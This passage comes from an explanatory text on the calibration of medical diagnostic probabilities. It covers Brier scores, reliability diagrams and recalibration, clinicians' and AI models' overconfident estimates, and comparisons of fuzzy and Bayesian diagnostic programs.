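*Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes a comparison of two formulas for the 10-year risk of heart disease and stroke, tested on 2 million British patients. The Framingham formula ranked patients very slightly better than QRISK2, with an AUC of 0.776 compared with 0.771, but it overestimated the risk. If treatment started at a risk of 20%, Framingham would have selected 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, and QRISK2 would have selected 110.

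Researchers report the AUC much more often than calibration. *A Critical Methodological Review of Clinical Scores*, which covers programs for diagnosing appendicitis in children, criticizes its whole field for this.

### The Brier score

Suppose a program gives 100 patients a probability of 0.45, and 30 of them have a thrombosis. The Brier score is the average of Lindley's penalty, the squared distance between the probability and the outcome. Lower scores are better:

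- Each of the 30 patients with a clot adds (1 − 0.45)² = 0.3025.
- Each of the 70 patients without one adds 0.45² = 0.2025.
- The average is 0.3 × 0.3025 + 0.7 × 0.2025 = 0.2325.

If the program had given all of them 0.30, the score would have been 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21, the lowest possible with a single probability for everyone. The improvement of 0.0225 is the square of the original error, 0.15.

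Only information that separates the patients can reduce the remaining 0.21. If another test split them into two groups of 50, one with 25 patients who have a clot and the other with 5, probabilities of 0.5 and 0.1 would lower the score to 0.17. The Brier score reflects both calibration and discrimination. It also depends on how common the disease is. Giving every patient the overall rate scores 0.25 when half of them have the disease and about 0.01 when 1% do, so a low score for a rare disease may reflect only its rarity.

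### Reliability diagrams

A reliability diagram shows where the probabilities go wrong. The researcher groups patients with similar probabilities, then plots the share of each group who have the disease against the group's average probability. With perfect calibration, every point lies on the diagonal. The table gives the data for such a diagram, from 400 invented patients that include the 100 above, together with two corrections explained below:

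| Program's probability | Patients | With thrombosis | After logistic adjustment | After isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 100 | 10 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 0.45 | 100 | 30 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| 0.60 | 100 | 28 | 0.37 | 0.29 |
| 0.80 | 100 | 60 | 0.56 | 0.60 |

All four points lie below the diagonal, because the program overestimates the risk in every group. The average gap, weighted by the size of each group, is the expected calibration error. Here it is (0.05 + 0.15 + 0.32 + 0.20) ÷ 4 = 0.18. This value depends on how the researcher forms the groups, and it misses errors that cancel out within a group.

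The calibration intercept and slope summarise the diagram in two numbers. Both come from fitting a line that predicts the logarithm of the odds of disease from the logarithm of the program's odds. The slope should be 1, and a slope below 1 means that the probabilities are too extreme. If the slope were 0.5 and the intercept 0, 75% of patients given a probability of 0.9 would have the disease, as would 25% of those given 0.1.

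Researchers estimate the intercept with the slope held at 1. The intercept should be 0, and a negative value means the probabilities are too high overall. For the 400 patients, the intercept is −0.95 and the slope is 0.81, so the program's probabilities are much too high and somewhat too extreme.

In their 2024 guidance, Van Calster and colleagues examine a real model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Among 894 women, its AUC was 0.91 and its slope was 0.93, both good. But its intercept was 0.81, and there were 23% more cancers than the model predicted. They recommend plotting the curve as well, since parts of it can be wrong even when the intercept is near 0 and the slope is near 1. The 2019 paper's suggested minimum for a precise curve is 200 patients with the disease and 200 without, so the invented group, with 128 thromboses, would be too small.

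### Correcting the probabilities

Logistic recalibration uses the fitted line as a correction. For the 400 patients, it is:

- New log odds = −0.88 + 0.81 × old log odds.

The constant differs from the −0.95 above because the slope can now change too. A probability of 0.45 has log odds of −0.20, which recalibration changes to −1.04, giving a new probability of 0.26.

Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher original probability never means a lower risk. It starts from the share of patients in each group who had a clot and merges neighbouring groups whose shares are out of order. In the table, 30% of the patients at 0.45 had a clot but only 28% of those at 0.60. The method merges the two groups and gives both a calibrated probability of 58 ÷ 200 = 0.29.

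Isotonic regression can fit any rising curve, but it needs a lot of data because it relies on the observed share of patients with the disease in each group. Logistic recalibration estimates only two numbers, so it works better with few patients, but it will get part of the curve wrong if the true shape is unusual.

Neither method improves discrimination, because logistic recalibration with a positive slope keeps the patients in the same order and isotonic regression changes the order only by creating ties. Recalibration can even seem to make a program worse. When Van Calster and colleagues recalibrated the ovarian model, its Brier score improved but its accuracy fell. They assumed that surgeons would operate more extensively at a probability of 10% or more, so raising the probabilities caught more cancers but also sent more women with benign tumours for major surgery. Accuracy counts both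 mistakes equally, whereas a 10% threshold implies that missing a cancer is nine times as bad as an unnecessary operation.

### Moving to another hospital

A correction that works in one hospital can fail in another. In the invented group, 32% of the patients had a thrombosis. Suppose the program moves to a clinic where only 16% do, but each finding is as common as before among patients with a clot and among patients without one. The prior odds fall from 0.47 to 0.19, so every patient's odds should be multiplied by 0.40. Patients with a corrected probability of 0.30 would now have a clot only about 15% of the time. Both corrections would still give them 0.30, because neither adjusts for the change in prevalence.

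A clinic that knows its own prevalence can correct the probabilities with Bayes' theorem by multiplying every patient's odds by 0.40, but only if nothing except prevalence has changed. Van Calster and colleagues (2019) describe a model for coronary artery disease developed on 5,677 patients, 31% of whom had the disease. In Innsbruck, 44% of 4,888 patients had it, yet the model's probabilities were too high, with an intercept of −1.04, and too extreme, with a slope of 0.63. Adjusting for the higher prevalence would have made them worse by raising them further. The researchers in Innsbruck had to estimate the weight of every finding again.

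Calibration also depends on other differences between hospitals, such as which patients doctors refer and how staff take measurements. These practices also change over time, so Van Calster and colleagues recommend monitoring a program wherever it is in use.

### One patient

Good calibration in a group does not make the probability right for each member. If a program gives each of 100 patients a 0.30 probability of a clot and 30 of them have one, it is well calibrated for that group. But if 50 of the patients have a risk of 10% and the other 50 have a risk of 50%, as in the example of the additional test, 0.30 is wrong for all of them.

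Smaller groups reduce this problem but do not remove it. A hospital could check only patients with a 2.8 cm difference, then only those who had also been in bed for four days, and then only those with a temperature of 37.8 °C. Eventually the group would contain only this patient, and the observed frequency would be 0 or 1, depending on the scan. Van Calster and colleagues use "strong calibration" to mean calibration for every combination of findings, and consider it unachievable in practice.

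One scan therefore cannot show that 0.30 was wrong for the patient with the swollen calf. A calibration study can only show that the program's probabilities have been reliable for similar patients, and which patients count as similar depends on the findings someone chose to record.

### How well do clinicians estimate?

Clinicians usually estimate probabilities without a program. Morgan, Pineles and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing*, gave 553 American doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants four short case descriptions from primary care. For each one, the practitioners estimated the probability of disease before a test, after a positive result and after a negative result. A panel of physicians took the correct ranges from published research. The table compares the practitioners' median estimates with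 those ranges:

| Disease | Before the test | After a positive result | After a negative result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 80% (evidence 25–42%) | 95% (46–65%) | 50% (10–19%) |
| Breast cancer | 5% (0.2–0.3%) | 50% (3–9%) | 5% (below 0.05%) |
| Reduced blood flow to the heart | 10% (1–4.4%) | 70% (2–11%) | 5% (0.43–2.5%) |
| Urinary tract infection | 20% (0–1%) | 80% (0–8.3%) | 5% (0–0.11%) |

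Every estimate is too high. Morgan and colleagues also calculated the likelihood ratio implied by each practitioner's estimates before and after the test. For a positive chest X-ray, the median implied ratio was 4.8, compared with 2.6 in the research. Even with the correct ratio, someone who started at 80% would have reached 91%, so most of the error in the pneumonia case came from the estimate made before the X-ray. For a positive exercise test of the heart, the median was 21, and the correct ratio is between 2.0 and 2.7. Starting from 10%, the correct ratio gives at most 23%, so the practitioners also greatly overestimated how much a positive result should raise the probability. For a negative mammogram, the median was 1, so the result did not change the typical estimate.

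The practitioners also answered a purely numerical question about a disease that affects 1 person in 1,000 and a test that detects every case but is also positive in 5% of healthy people. They estimated the chance that a person with a positive result has the disease, and their median answer was 95%. The correct answer is about 2%, because among 1,000 people there would be 1 true positive and about 50 false positives.

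These errors would affect treatment. After the positive exercise test, 78% said they would treat the patient for heart disease, and 72.5% said they would give antibiotics for pneumonia even after a negative X-ray.

The survey is a limited test of calibration because it compared the estimates with published ranges, not with what happened to the practitioners' own patients, and about half of the practitioners were still in training. One participant objected that estimating probabilities "isn't how you do medicine". The urinary case described a man with bacteria in his urine but no pain, and doctors now distinguish this condition from an infection. Some practitioners may have estimated the probability of bacteria, in which case part of the error came from how they defined the disease.

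Later studies also suggest that clinicians overestimate diagnostic probabilities. One is *Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results*. Another, *The impact of a rapid home test on telehealth decision-making for influenza*, compared clinicians' estimates with those of a prediction rule. Of the clinicians' estimates, 56% were above the rule's range, 23% were within it and 21% were below. Most of the underestimates were for high-risk patients. The rule's probabilities are also estimates, so this is weaker evidence than a comparison with outcomes.

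AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on healthcare quality, blames a lack of training tied to clinical work. How the numbers are presented also matters. The paper on family physicians cites an experiment in which 8% of estimates were successful when clinicians saw a test's sensitivity and specificity, 34% when they saw likelihood ratios and 73% with a graph.

### "Likely" and "consistent with"

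Clinicians mostly express probabilities in words instead of numbers. A radiologist's report may describe pneumonia as "possible" or "likely", and the doctor who reads it has to decide what to do based on that word. "Likely" describes a probability, but it is vague in the same way as "severe". A probability of 0.95 is clearly likely, 0.2 clearly is not, and 0.55 is borderline.

The phrase "consistent with pneumonia" is even harder to calibrate. Taken literally, it means only that nothing in the image conflicts with pneumonia. This is closer to a possibility than a probability, because many images are consistent with several diseases. But a radiologist may use the phrase to mean that pneumonia is the probable diagnosis.

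In the 1980s, the psychologist Alf Zimmer used fuzzy sets to measure what people mean by words for uncertainty. Zimmer (2013), in *The Estimation of Subjective Probabilities via Categorical Judgments of Uncertainty*, describes showing people patterns of dots and varying the share of white ones from 5% to 95% to find the range each person's words covered. People differed in how many words they used and what they meant by them. Zimmer then had them answer quiz questions and say how confident they were in each answer. For 57 people who used five words, the middle of each word's range agreed well with their estimated chance of being right.

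Zimmer also repeated a classic experiment in which people revise their estimates too little when they see new evidence. Some participants answered in words, which Zimmer translated using their personal ranges, and their estimates came close to those given by Bayes' theorem. Those who answered in numbers did only slightly better than people in the original experiment. This suggests that people can express what they know better in words than in numbers. But the tasks were very different from diagnosis, and hospital reports rarely include their writers' personal ranges.

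In *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty*, Wang, Lam and colleagues (2024) checked the certainty radiologists expressed in chest X-ray reports against reports of later, matching CT scans. They used 2,662 pairs of reports from a Boston hospital and treated the CT report as the correct answer because CT shows more detail. They took the meaning of each phrase expressing certainty from an existing survey of radiologists. Answers for the same phrase varied, so they represented each phrase as a spread of probabilities instead of a single number.

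For example, one possible curve for "maybe" peaks at 0.5 and falls to zero at 0 and 1. About 30% of its area lies between 0.4 and 0.6. In the reliability diagram, a report with "maybe" therefore counts as 0.3 of a report in that band, and the remaining 0.7 is divided among the other bands. The Viennese group had counted patients with vague findings in a similar way.

The radiologists were generally underconfident when they used words like "possibly" and overconfident when they used words like "likely". The errors also varied between diseases and between individual radiologists. Ordinary recalibration adjusts numbers, for example from 0.7 to 0.6, but radiology reports use words, so Wang and colleagues calculated which phrases radiologists should swap. For fluid in the lungs, their method recommends "may" in place of some uses of "present" and "likely". The swaps improved the calibration and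 Brier scores on reports set aside for testing, but nobody has yet shown that radiologists would or could follow the advice.

Two different errors can produce the same result in this study. Suppose the survey puts "likely" at around 0.7, but only half of the patients with "likely" in their reports have the disease. The radiologist may have misjudged the images, or may use "likely" for anything above 0.4. It is impossible to tell which from the outcomes, because nobody recorded the probability the radiologist had in mind. A doctor who receives many reports from the same radiologist does not need to know. The doctor can count how often patients have the disease when that radiologist writes "likely", and use that frequency, here 0.5.

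That remedy needs the outcomes and a fairly consistent writer. *CheXthought* (2026), a large collection of written reasoning about chest X-rays, suggests that hedging can convey surprisingly little. The writers sensibly hedged more often when the image was poor (84% of cases) than when it was good (44%). But 23.0% of all readings were confident and disagreed with the original report, while 22.7% were hedged and agreed with it. Since about 61% of readings were hedged overall, these figures imply that confident readings agreed with the report about 42% of the time and hedged ones about 37%. The original report can also be wrong, so these rates don't measure accuracy.

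### Diagnostic AI

AI models that read medical images tend to be overconfident. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026) summarises studies that consistently found this, and that found calibration gets worse when new patients differ from those in the training data. A model's stated confidence is a poor guide to whether its answer is right, in radiology and other specialties.

Wang and colleagues compared language models' confidence expressed in numbers with their confidence expressed in words on general questions. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, a 2024 model, the calibration error on science exam questions was 0.18 with numbers and 0.07 with phrases. On questions that invite common misconceptions, it was 0.52 with numbers and 0.22 with phrases. The lower error with phrases resembles Zimmer's result for people, although a standard recalibration reduced both errors on the misconception questions to 0.11.

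A language model has done better than clinicians at estimating probabilities in medical cases. *Artificial Intelligence vs Clinician Performance in Estimating Probabilities of Diagnoses* gave a model Morgan and colleagues' questions 100 times each. Its error was smaller than the practitioners' before the test and after a negative result in all five cases, including the numerical question. After a negative chest X-ray, its median probability of pneumonia was 25%, compared with 50% for the practitioners and an evidence-based range of 10–19%. But it still overestimated, giving 72% before the X-ray. In the urinary case, its median of 26% was further from the truth than the practitioners' 20%, but its average error was lower because its answers varied less.

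*When Confidence Fails* (2026) tests models on medical multiple-choice questions that contain uncertain information or have no correct option. If none of the options is right, a calibrated model's confidence should fall towards 0. *DDX-TRACE* (2026) asks models that read both text and images to divide their probability among four diagnoses. Several models gave a substantial share to clinically unacceptable diagnoses, even when their list also included a plausible one.

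*DDX-TRACE* scores calibration with a variant of the Brier score that replaces the usual target of 0 or 1 with a grade for how good the diagnosis is. If a diagnosis is half right, a model with a confidence of 0.5 gets a perfect score. That is reasonable if the confidence means the expected grade, but not if it means the probability that the diagnosis is correct. This is the same distinction as the one between a degree of truth and a degree of belief.

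*From Answers to Arguments* (2026) describes a model that attaches "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to its diagnoses. In a test with 50 cases and five runs of each, a new training method reduced the share of answers that were wrong but had high confidence from 17.4% to 3.1%. Accuracy rose with each level of confidence and reached 82.2% for "high". These figures imply that the model rated only about 17% of its answers "high", so part of the improvement may come from rarely giving that rating, since a model that never gave it would make no such errors.

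Calibration can also improve without a model getting much better at telling patients from healthy people. In *Prompts Without Evidence* (2026), models estimated the probability that a person had depression. Adding introductory text to the prompt improved both the expected calibration error and the Brier score, but it raised the estimated probability of depression for healthy people as well as for patients. The text probably improved calibration mainly by raising estimates that had been too low on average.

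### When the experts disagree

Every calibration check assumes that the true diagnosis is known. This is nearly true for thrombosis, but a scan can miss a clot. If the scan found clots in 30 of the 100 patients and missed them in 5 more, the true frequency would be 35%, and the program's estimate of 0.45 would be too high by 10 percentage points rather than 15.

For many diseases, the reference diagnosis is the opinion of a panel. Researchers usually take a majority vote, which treats an image that 6 of 10 experts consider positive the same as one on which all 10 agree. Lionetti, Gröger and colleagues (2025) argue in *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* that this rewards the wrong models. Suppose model A gives the image with six positive votes a probability of 0.6 and model B gives it 1. Against the majority vote, A has a Brier penalty of 0.16 and B has none. Averaged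 over the ten votes, A's penalty is 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24, while B's is 0.40 because its certainty conflicts with four of the votes.

Lionetti and colleagues applied the same idea to ranking measures, counting such an image as 0.6 of a positive case and 0.4 of a negative one. On skin photographs and chest X-rays, this often changed which model ranked first. The model rankings were also more stable when the researchers resampled the experts' labels.

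*Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth* (Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues, 2023) used lists of possible diagnoses from several dermatologists for each case. In one case, the leading diagnoses were haemangioma, a harmless growth of blood vessels, and melanoma, a dangerous cancer. Model A's three suggestions included haemangioma but not melanoma, and model B's included both. If the reference diagnosis were haemangioma alone, both models would be right. Stutz and colleagues instead drew 1,000 plausible rankings of the diagnoses from the dermatologists' lists. Under one of their two statistical methods, model A's suggestions included the top diagnosis in 70% of the rankings and model B's in all of them. Over the whole test set, a model's accuracy could vary by up to 4 percentage points depending on the rankings drawn.

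*Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification of Breast-Cancer Pathology AI Agreement* (2026) cites a study in which the measured accuracy of an AI program for breast tissue depended heavily on which experts were on the reference panel.

The share of raters who choose a label can mean different things. Some of the labels that Lionetti and colleagues used are for vague features, such as whether a mole is asymmetrical. If 60% of raters call a mole asymmetrical, 0.6 can be its degree of membership in the set of asymmetrical moles. Other labels are for conditions such as a collapsed lung, which a CT scan can usually confirm or rule out. If 6 of 10 radiologists see a collapsed lung on an X-ray, the probability that the patient has one could be 0.6, 0.3 or 0.9. To find out, a hospital would have to follow up many patients whose X-rays got six of ten votes and count how many had a collapsed lung.

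## Which approach has performed better in comparisons?

A hospital can check the Bayesian 0.45 for the patient's thrombosis against how often similar patients have thrombosis, but it cannot check CADIAG-2's 0.4 this way because that number is not a predicted frequency. Researchers who compare the two approaches therefore tend to ignore the numbers and count how often each program reaches the right answer. Few such comparisons exist. The most careful ones lacked either patients or a fuzzy program, and those with both are mostly small.

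### Sixty volunteers and a faulty machine

Vaughan, Perrin and colleagues (2013), in *Comparing Expert Systems Built Using Different Uncertain Inference Systems*, describe a 1989 experiment on how easily people can use each formalism. Sixty volunteers from the aerospace company McDonnell Douglas first learned to judge from temperature and pressure readings whether a fictitious machine was faulty, practicing until they were right about 85% of the time. Ten people then used each of six formalisms to build small diagnostic programs. Each person adjusted their program until satisfied and ran it on 30 new cases.

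The machine was faulty in 90% of cases when both readings were high, 20% when only one was high and 10% when neither was. A perfect program would therefore average 0.90 when the readings agreed and 0.80 when they conflicted.

| Formalism | Share correct, readings agree | Share correct, readings conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Simplified probability | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| Dempster-Shafer theory, which can leave some belief uncommitted | 0.93 | 0.60 |
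| Fuzzy sets | 0.84 | 0.57 |
| Linear regression | 0.85 | 0.53 |
| EMYCIN, which uses MYCIN's certainty factors | 0.90 | 0.31 |
| PROSPECTOR, a method from a program for finding minerals | 0.85 | 0.26 |

The gap between 0.74 and 0.57 was not statistically significant, though it looks large. Only the EMYCIN and PROSPECTOR programs did significantly worse on conflicting readings than programs did on consistent ones. If the test cases had the same mix as the training cases, each program was tested on only about nine conflicts.

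The task also suited simplified probability unusually well. That formalism required the share of faulty machines under each of the four combinations of readings, which is how the researchers had generated the cases. The fuzzy formalism required eight numbers to define "high" for each reading, plus rules with strengths. The cases also included few of the borderline readings that fuzzy sets are good at handling, because normal temperatures averaged 180 and high ones 200, both with a standard deviation of 5.

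The EMYCIN and PROSPECTOR volunteers had learned the task as well as the others, yet their programs greatly overestimated the chance of a fault when only one reading was high. Vaughan and colleagues suspect that these volunteers could not see how their rules and numbers affected one another. At least one person built a very accurate program with each formalism, so the experiment measures how easily beginners can use the formalisms more than how accurate the formalisms can be. The task was also much simpler than medical diagnosis, with only two readings and one possible fault.

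### The same numbers under different rules

In the 1986 paper *A Framework for Comparing Uncertain Inference Systems to Probability*, Wise and Henrion (2013) compared the rules themselves, without users or patients. They read a degree of membership as the probability that an expert would apply the word, and asked which assumptions would make probability theory give the same results as the fuzzy rules. Taking minimums and maximums amounts to assuming that findings overlap as much as possible. Their fuzzy version also assumes that the conclusion is never true when the rule's condition is false.

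The last assumption matters for the clinician who was 60% sure that one calf was more than 3 cm larger than the other. With the Norwegian clot rates of 33% for patients with that swelling and 15% for the others, the probability of a clot was 0.26. A program that has only the 33% must assume something about patients without the swelling:

- The fuzzy version assumes that none of them has a clot, and gives 0.6 × 0.33 = 0.20.
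- The version that Wise and Henrion call independence assumes that half of them do, and gives 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.40.

Here the fuzzy version is closer, because clots are uncommon in patients without the swelling. In Wise and Henrion's example, a rule with two findings, the fuzzy version gave the lowest probabilities and independence stayed close to their benchmark, maximum entropy. Maximum entropy fills in missing probabilities while adding as little information as possible. It is itself a probabilistic method, and it sets an unknown probability to one half unless something suggests otherwise, so the comparison favoured independence.

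Heckerman (2013), in *An Empirical Comparison of Three Inference Methods*, reports a test from 1988 on real cases. It used Pathfinder, the program for diagnosing diseases of the lymph nodes. Heckerman kept the expert's probabilities fixed and changed only the method of combining them:

- Simple Bayes multiplies the probabilities of the findings in each disease, as Warner's heart program did.
- Odds-likelihood updating multiplies likelihood ratios, which also requires findings to be independent among patients without the disease. MYCIN's certainty factors work in nearly the same way.
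- A method loosely based on Dempster-Shafer theory takes the probability of the disease given each finding and combines these with MYCIN's formula, *a* + *b* − *ab*.

A trainee pathologist listed the findings in 26 difficult cases. Heckerman dropped two that had confused the expert. For the other 24, the expert gave his own probabilities and rated each method's from 0 to 10. Heckerman compared the diagnosis each method favoured with the best choice under the expert's probabilities. To measure how much a mistake mattered, the expert said what risk of immediate death he would accept to avoid it, in micromorts (one-in-a-million chances of death).

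| Method | Expert's rating | Same diagnosis as the expert's best choice | Average loss from errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Bayes | 8.52 | 17 of 24 | 831 micromorts |
| Odds-likelihood | 7.33 | 17 of 24 | 831 micromorts |
| Dempster-Shafer variant | 0.03 | 12 of 24 | 10,587 micromorts |

The difference between the top and bottom rows is about 10,000 micromorts, or an extra 1% risk of death for each patient. The variant still chose the same diagnosis as the expert in half of the cases, so counting correct diagnoses would not have shown how bad its numbers were. The difference in ratings between simple Bayes and odds-likelihood is less certain (significance level 0.07).

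This test included no fuzzy program, but the result is relevant to CADIAG-2 because the variant used the same kind of input. CADIAG-2's strength of confirmation is also the share of patients with a finding who have the disease. Suppose a disease has a probability of 0.2 and ten findings are equally common with and without it. Each finding then has a strength of 0.2, and the variant combines them into 1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 0.89, although the findings provide no evidence either way. CADIAG-2 takes the maximum, so its result would stay at 0.2. Heckerman also blames the variant's poor results on the little weight it gives to evidence against a disease, a weakness CADIAG-2 shares. In the variant, a finding that never occurs with a disease leaves the disease's score unchanged. CADIAG-2 excludes the disease when such a finding is present, but it ignores weaker evidence against it.

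### Pathfinder with and without independence

Heckerman later measured how much the independence assumption had reduced accuracy. Pathfinder III used simple Bayes, and Pathfinder IV was the Bayesian network with arrows between related findings. A community pathologist entered the findings for 53 cases into both. The expert then rated the two sets of probabilities without knowing which program had produced each set.

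Pathfinder IV had an average rating of 8.94, compared with 7.99 for Pathfinder III. It matched the expert's best choice in 50 cases instead of 47, and the average loss fell from 340 to 16 micromorts. That fall depends on the few cases in which either program differed from the expert, and its significance level is 0.08. Pathfinder IV took about 40 more hours to build. The expert valued a micromort at $20, which made the improvement worth about $6,000 per patient, so the extra work would have paid for itself within three cases.

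Modeling dependencies between findings explained only part of the improvement. Heckerman examined the 12 cases in which Pathfinder IV scored clearly higher. In three, the pathologist had entered findings that depend on each other, the situation the network was designed for. In five, building the network had required the expert to answer more specific questions, and the answers were better. In two, the expert had learned more since building the earlier version.

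In both Pathfinder studies, the expert who had supplied the probabilities also judged the results, so the studies show which method best reproduces the expert's opinion. Heckerman did not use the patients' true diseases because, in a separate study that did, a pathologist's mistakes completely hid the difference between the two versions. The pathologist, who was not a lymph node specialist, had missed some features and misidentified others. For an ordinary user, then, identifying the features correctly mattered more than whether the program allowed for dependence between them.

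### Fuzzy and probabilistic programs on the same patients

In one of the larger comparisons, Ambags and colleagues studied 2,599 patients with kidney disease. Their figures imply that about 26% of the patients reached the final stage. Among 1,000 patients, the fuzzy tree would then find about 26 more of those who reached it than logistic regression would, but raise about 81 more false alarms. That trade-off is worthwhile if missing a patient is more than three times as bad as a false alarm. But with well-calibrated probabilities, a doctor who thinks so would set the threshold for logistic regression below 0.25, not at the 0.5 used in the comparison.

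*A New Fuzzy-Based Classification Method for Use in Smart/Precision Medicine* (Zaitseva, Levashenko and colleagues, 2023) compared fuzzy and ordinary versions of several methods, including naive Bayes, another name for simple Bayes. The data were recordings of brain activity, some made during epileptic seizures; blood tests from 78 rats with and without tumours; and the records of 177 intensive care patients with Covid-19, whose survival the programs had to predict. The last row of the table, which is not from the paper, gives the accuracy of always choosing the more common group.

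| Method | Brain recordings | Rats | Covid-19 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzy decision tree | 99.5% | 87.2% | 86.7% |
| Ordinary decision tree | 98.1% | 85.9% | 83.5% |
| Fuzzy naive Bayes | 95.2% | not tested | 81.6% |
| Naive Bayes | 96.2% | 83.3% | 81.6% |
| Always the commoner group | 80% | 53% | about 85% |

The fuzzy tree has the highest accuracy in every column of Zaitseva and colleagues' table. They conclude that fuzzy classifiers perform at least as well as ordinary ones, but the table does not support this for naive Bayes, whose fuzzy version was less accurate on the brain recordings and equally accurate on the Covid-19 patients.

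The fuzzy tree's lead in the rat data is also very small. It classified 68 of the 78 animals correctly, compared with 67 for the ordinary tree and 65 for naive Bayes. With 78 animals, an observed accuracy of 87% is compatible with a true accuracy of about 78% to 93%, a range that includes the results of every method tested. Confirming a lead of one animal in 78 would take several thousand animals. The researchers tried many settings for each method, which is fair, but they reported the best result each one achieved. This makes every method look better than it is, especially those with more settings to try.

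The Covid-19 column is even less informative because the two outcomes were so unequal. The naive Bayes figures are consistent with a test on 89 patients in one group and 14 in the other, with only 2 of the 14 classified correctly. Naive Bayes therefore had a specificity of 14%, although its accuracy was 82%. Always choosing the more common outcome would have been more accurate. The fuzzy tree did better in the smaller group, but its percentages are consistent with 9 correct out of 16 patients, not 14. The fuzzy and ordinary trees were apparently not tested on exactly the same patients, and a difference of two patients is enough to affect a comparison this small.

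The researchers cut 500 brain recordings into 4,000 pieces, but pieces of one recording resemble each other. If some are in the training data and others in the test data, a program can score well by recognising the recording. Each of the three datasets came from a single source, with no test at another hospital or laboratory. The paper reports accuracy, sensitivity, specificity, precision and F1 (a combination of precision and sensitivity), none of which measures calibration. These measures therefore miss the best-known fault of naive Bayes, which is that it can count related findings twice and give probabilities that are far too extreme, even when it chooses the right group.

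*Identifying on admission patients likely to develop acute kidney injury in hospital* is better designed to show whether fuzzy rules improve or reduce performance. The study paired each of three fuzzy models with an equivalent logistic regression to see whether the fuzzy version lost accuracy. It set each model's decision threshold before validation and kept it unchanged. It scored the models by AUC, sensitivity and specificity, which do not measure calibration.

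Shukla, Mehra and Muhuri (2025), in *Fuzzy Sets-Based Approaches for Improved Medical Diagnosis*, review many other programs, usually giving a single accuracy figure for each, some as high as 99.14% (for liver disease). Figures from different studies don't show which approach is better, because one program may have been tested on easier cases than another. One study they cite compared naive Bayes with a method based on fuzzy relations, the idea behind CADIAG-2, on clinical datasets and found the fuzzy method only "insignificantly superior". They also mention a program for sleep disorders that had advantages over Bayesian analysis, but give no numbers.

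### From published programs to working ones

The method that performs best in comparisons is not always the one hospitals use. In the early 1990s, Elkan searched databases of more than 1.3 million papers published since 1988 and found no working expert systems that relied mainly on fuzzy logic to reason under uncertainty. At a 1993 conference on applications of AI, three of the 16 working systems used fuzzy logic. All three used it to convert measurements into degrees of membership, then used other methods for the reasoning.

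Elkan relied on abstracts and on papers from 1988 onwards, so the search would have missed the main papers on CADIAG-2. It found many fuzzy controllers, which adjust machines such as a car's automatic transmission. Elkan attributed their success to features that have little to do with fuzzy logic. A typical controller has fewer than 100 rules, no rule depends on the conclusion of another, and engineers can tune it by watching the machine respond. Doctors rarely get such quick feedback on a diagnosis, and may learn weeks later, or never, that it was wrong.

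The pattern in medical publications was similar. Steimann sorted the 191 MEDLINE articles on fuzzy sets by technique. About half dealt with classification, and the rest were split fairly evenly between control and inference (chains of if-then rules like those in CADIAG-2). Articles on control multiplied between 1986 and 1995, while those on inference hardly increased. By then, neural networks had overtaken both fuzzy and Bayesian methods in number of articles. Part of the apparent growth in fuzzy articles after 1992 arose because MEDLINE introduced "Fuzzy-Logic" as an index term that year.

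Probability was also slow to reach working diagnostic programs, although its reputation among designers improved. Edward Shortliffe, who had built MYCIN without probabilities in the 1970s, had doubted that anyone could build a large and effective system on formal probability theory. In his foreword to Heckerman's 1991 book on Pathfinder, he wrote that the program had removed this doubt.

Recent counts of papers provide little evidence about which approach performs better. Alizadehsani, Roshanzamir and colleagues (2020), in *Handling of uncertainty in medical data using machine learning and probability theory*, reviewed 165 papers and list Bayesian inference and fuzzy systems among the six most common methods. They had used those six methods as search terms, so the search largely determined the list. Shukla and colleagues found 1,003 publications on fuzzy medical diagnosis up to 2024, seven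 of them retracted. They group the research by disease and technique, not by whether any hospital uses the program. Many of the newer studies combine fuzzy sets with neural networks, for example to outline tumours in brain scans, so fuzzy sets are often one component of a larger program.

Fuzzy sets have a similar supporting role in MONI, Vienna's infection monitoring program and one of the few hospital programs known to use them. Probability is far more common in practice, but rarely as a Bayesian network that a doctor can inspect. Doctors are more likely to see it as a points score like the Wells score, a regression formula for the risk of heart disease, or the confidence an AI model gives for its answer. AI models do not usually calculate that confidence from stated prior probabilities and likelihood ratios, so doctors cannot check the steps and have to rely on calibration studies.
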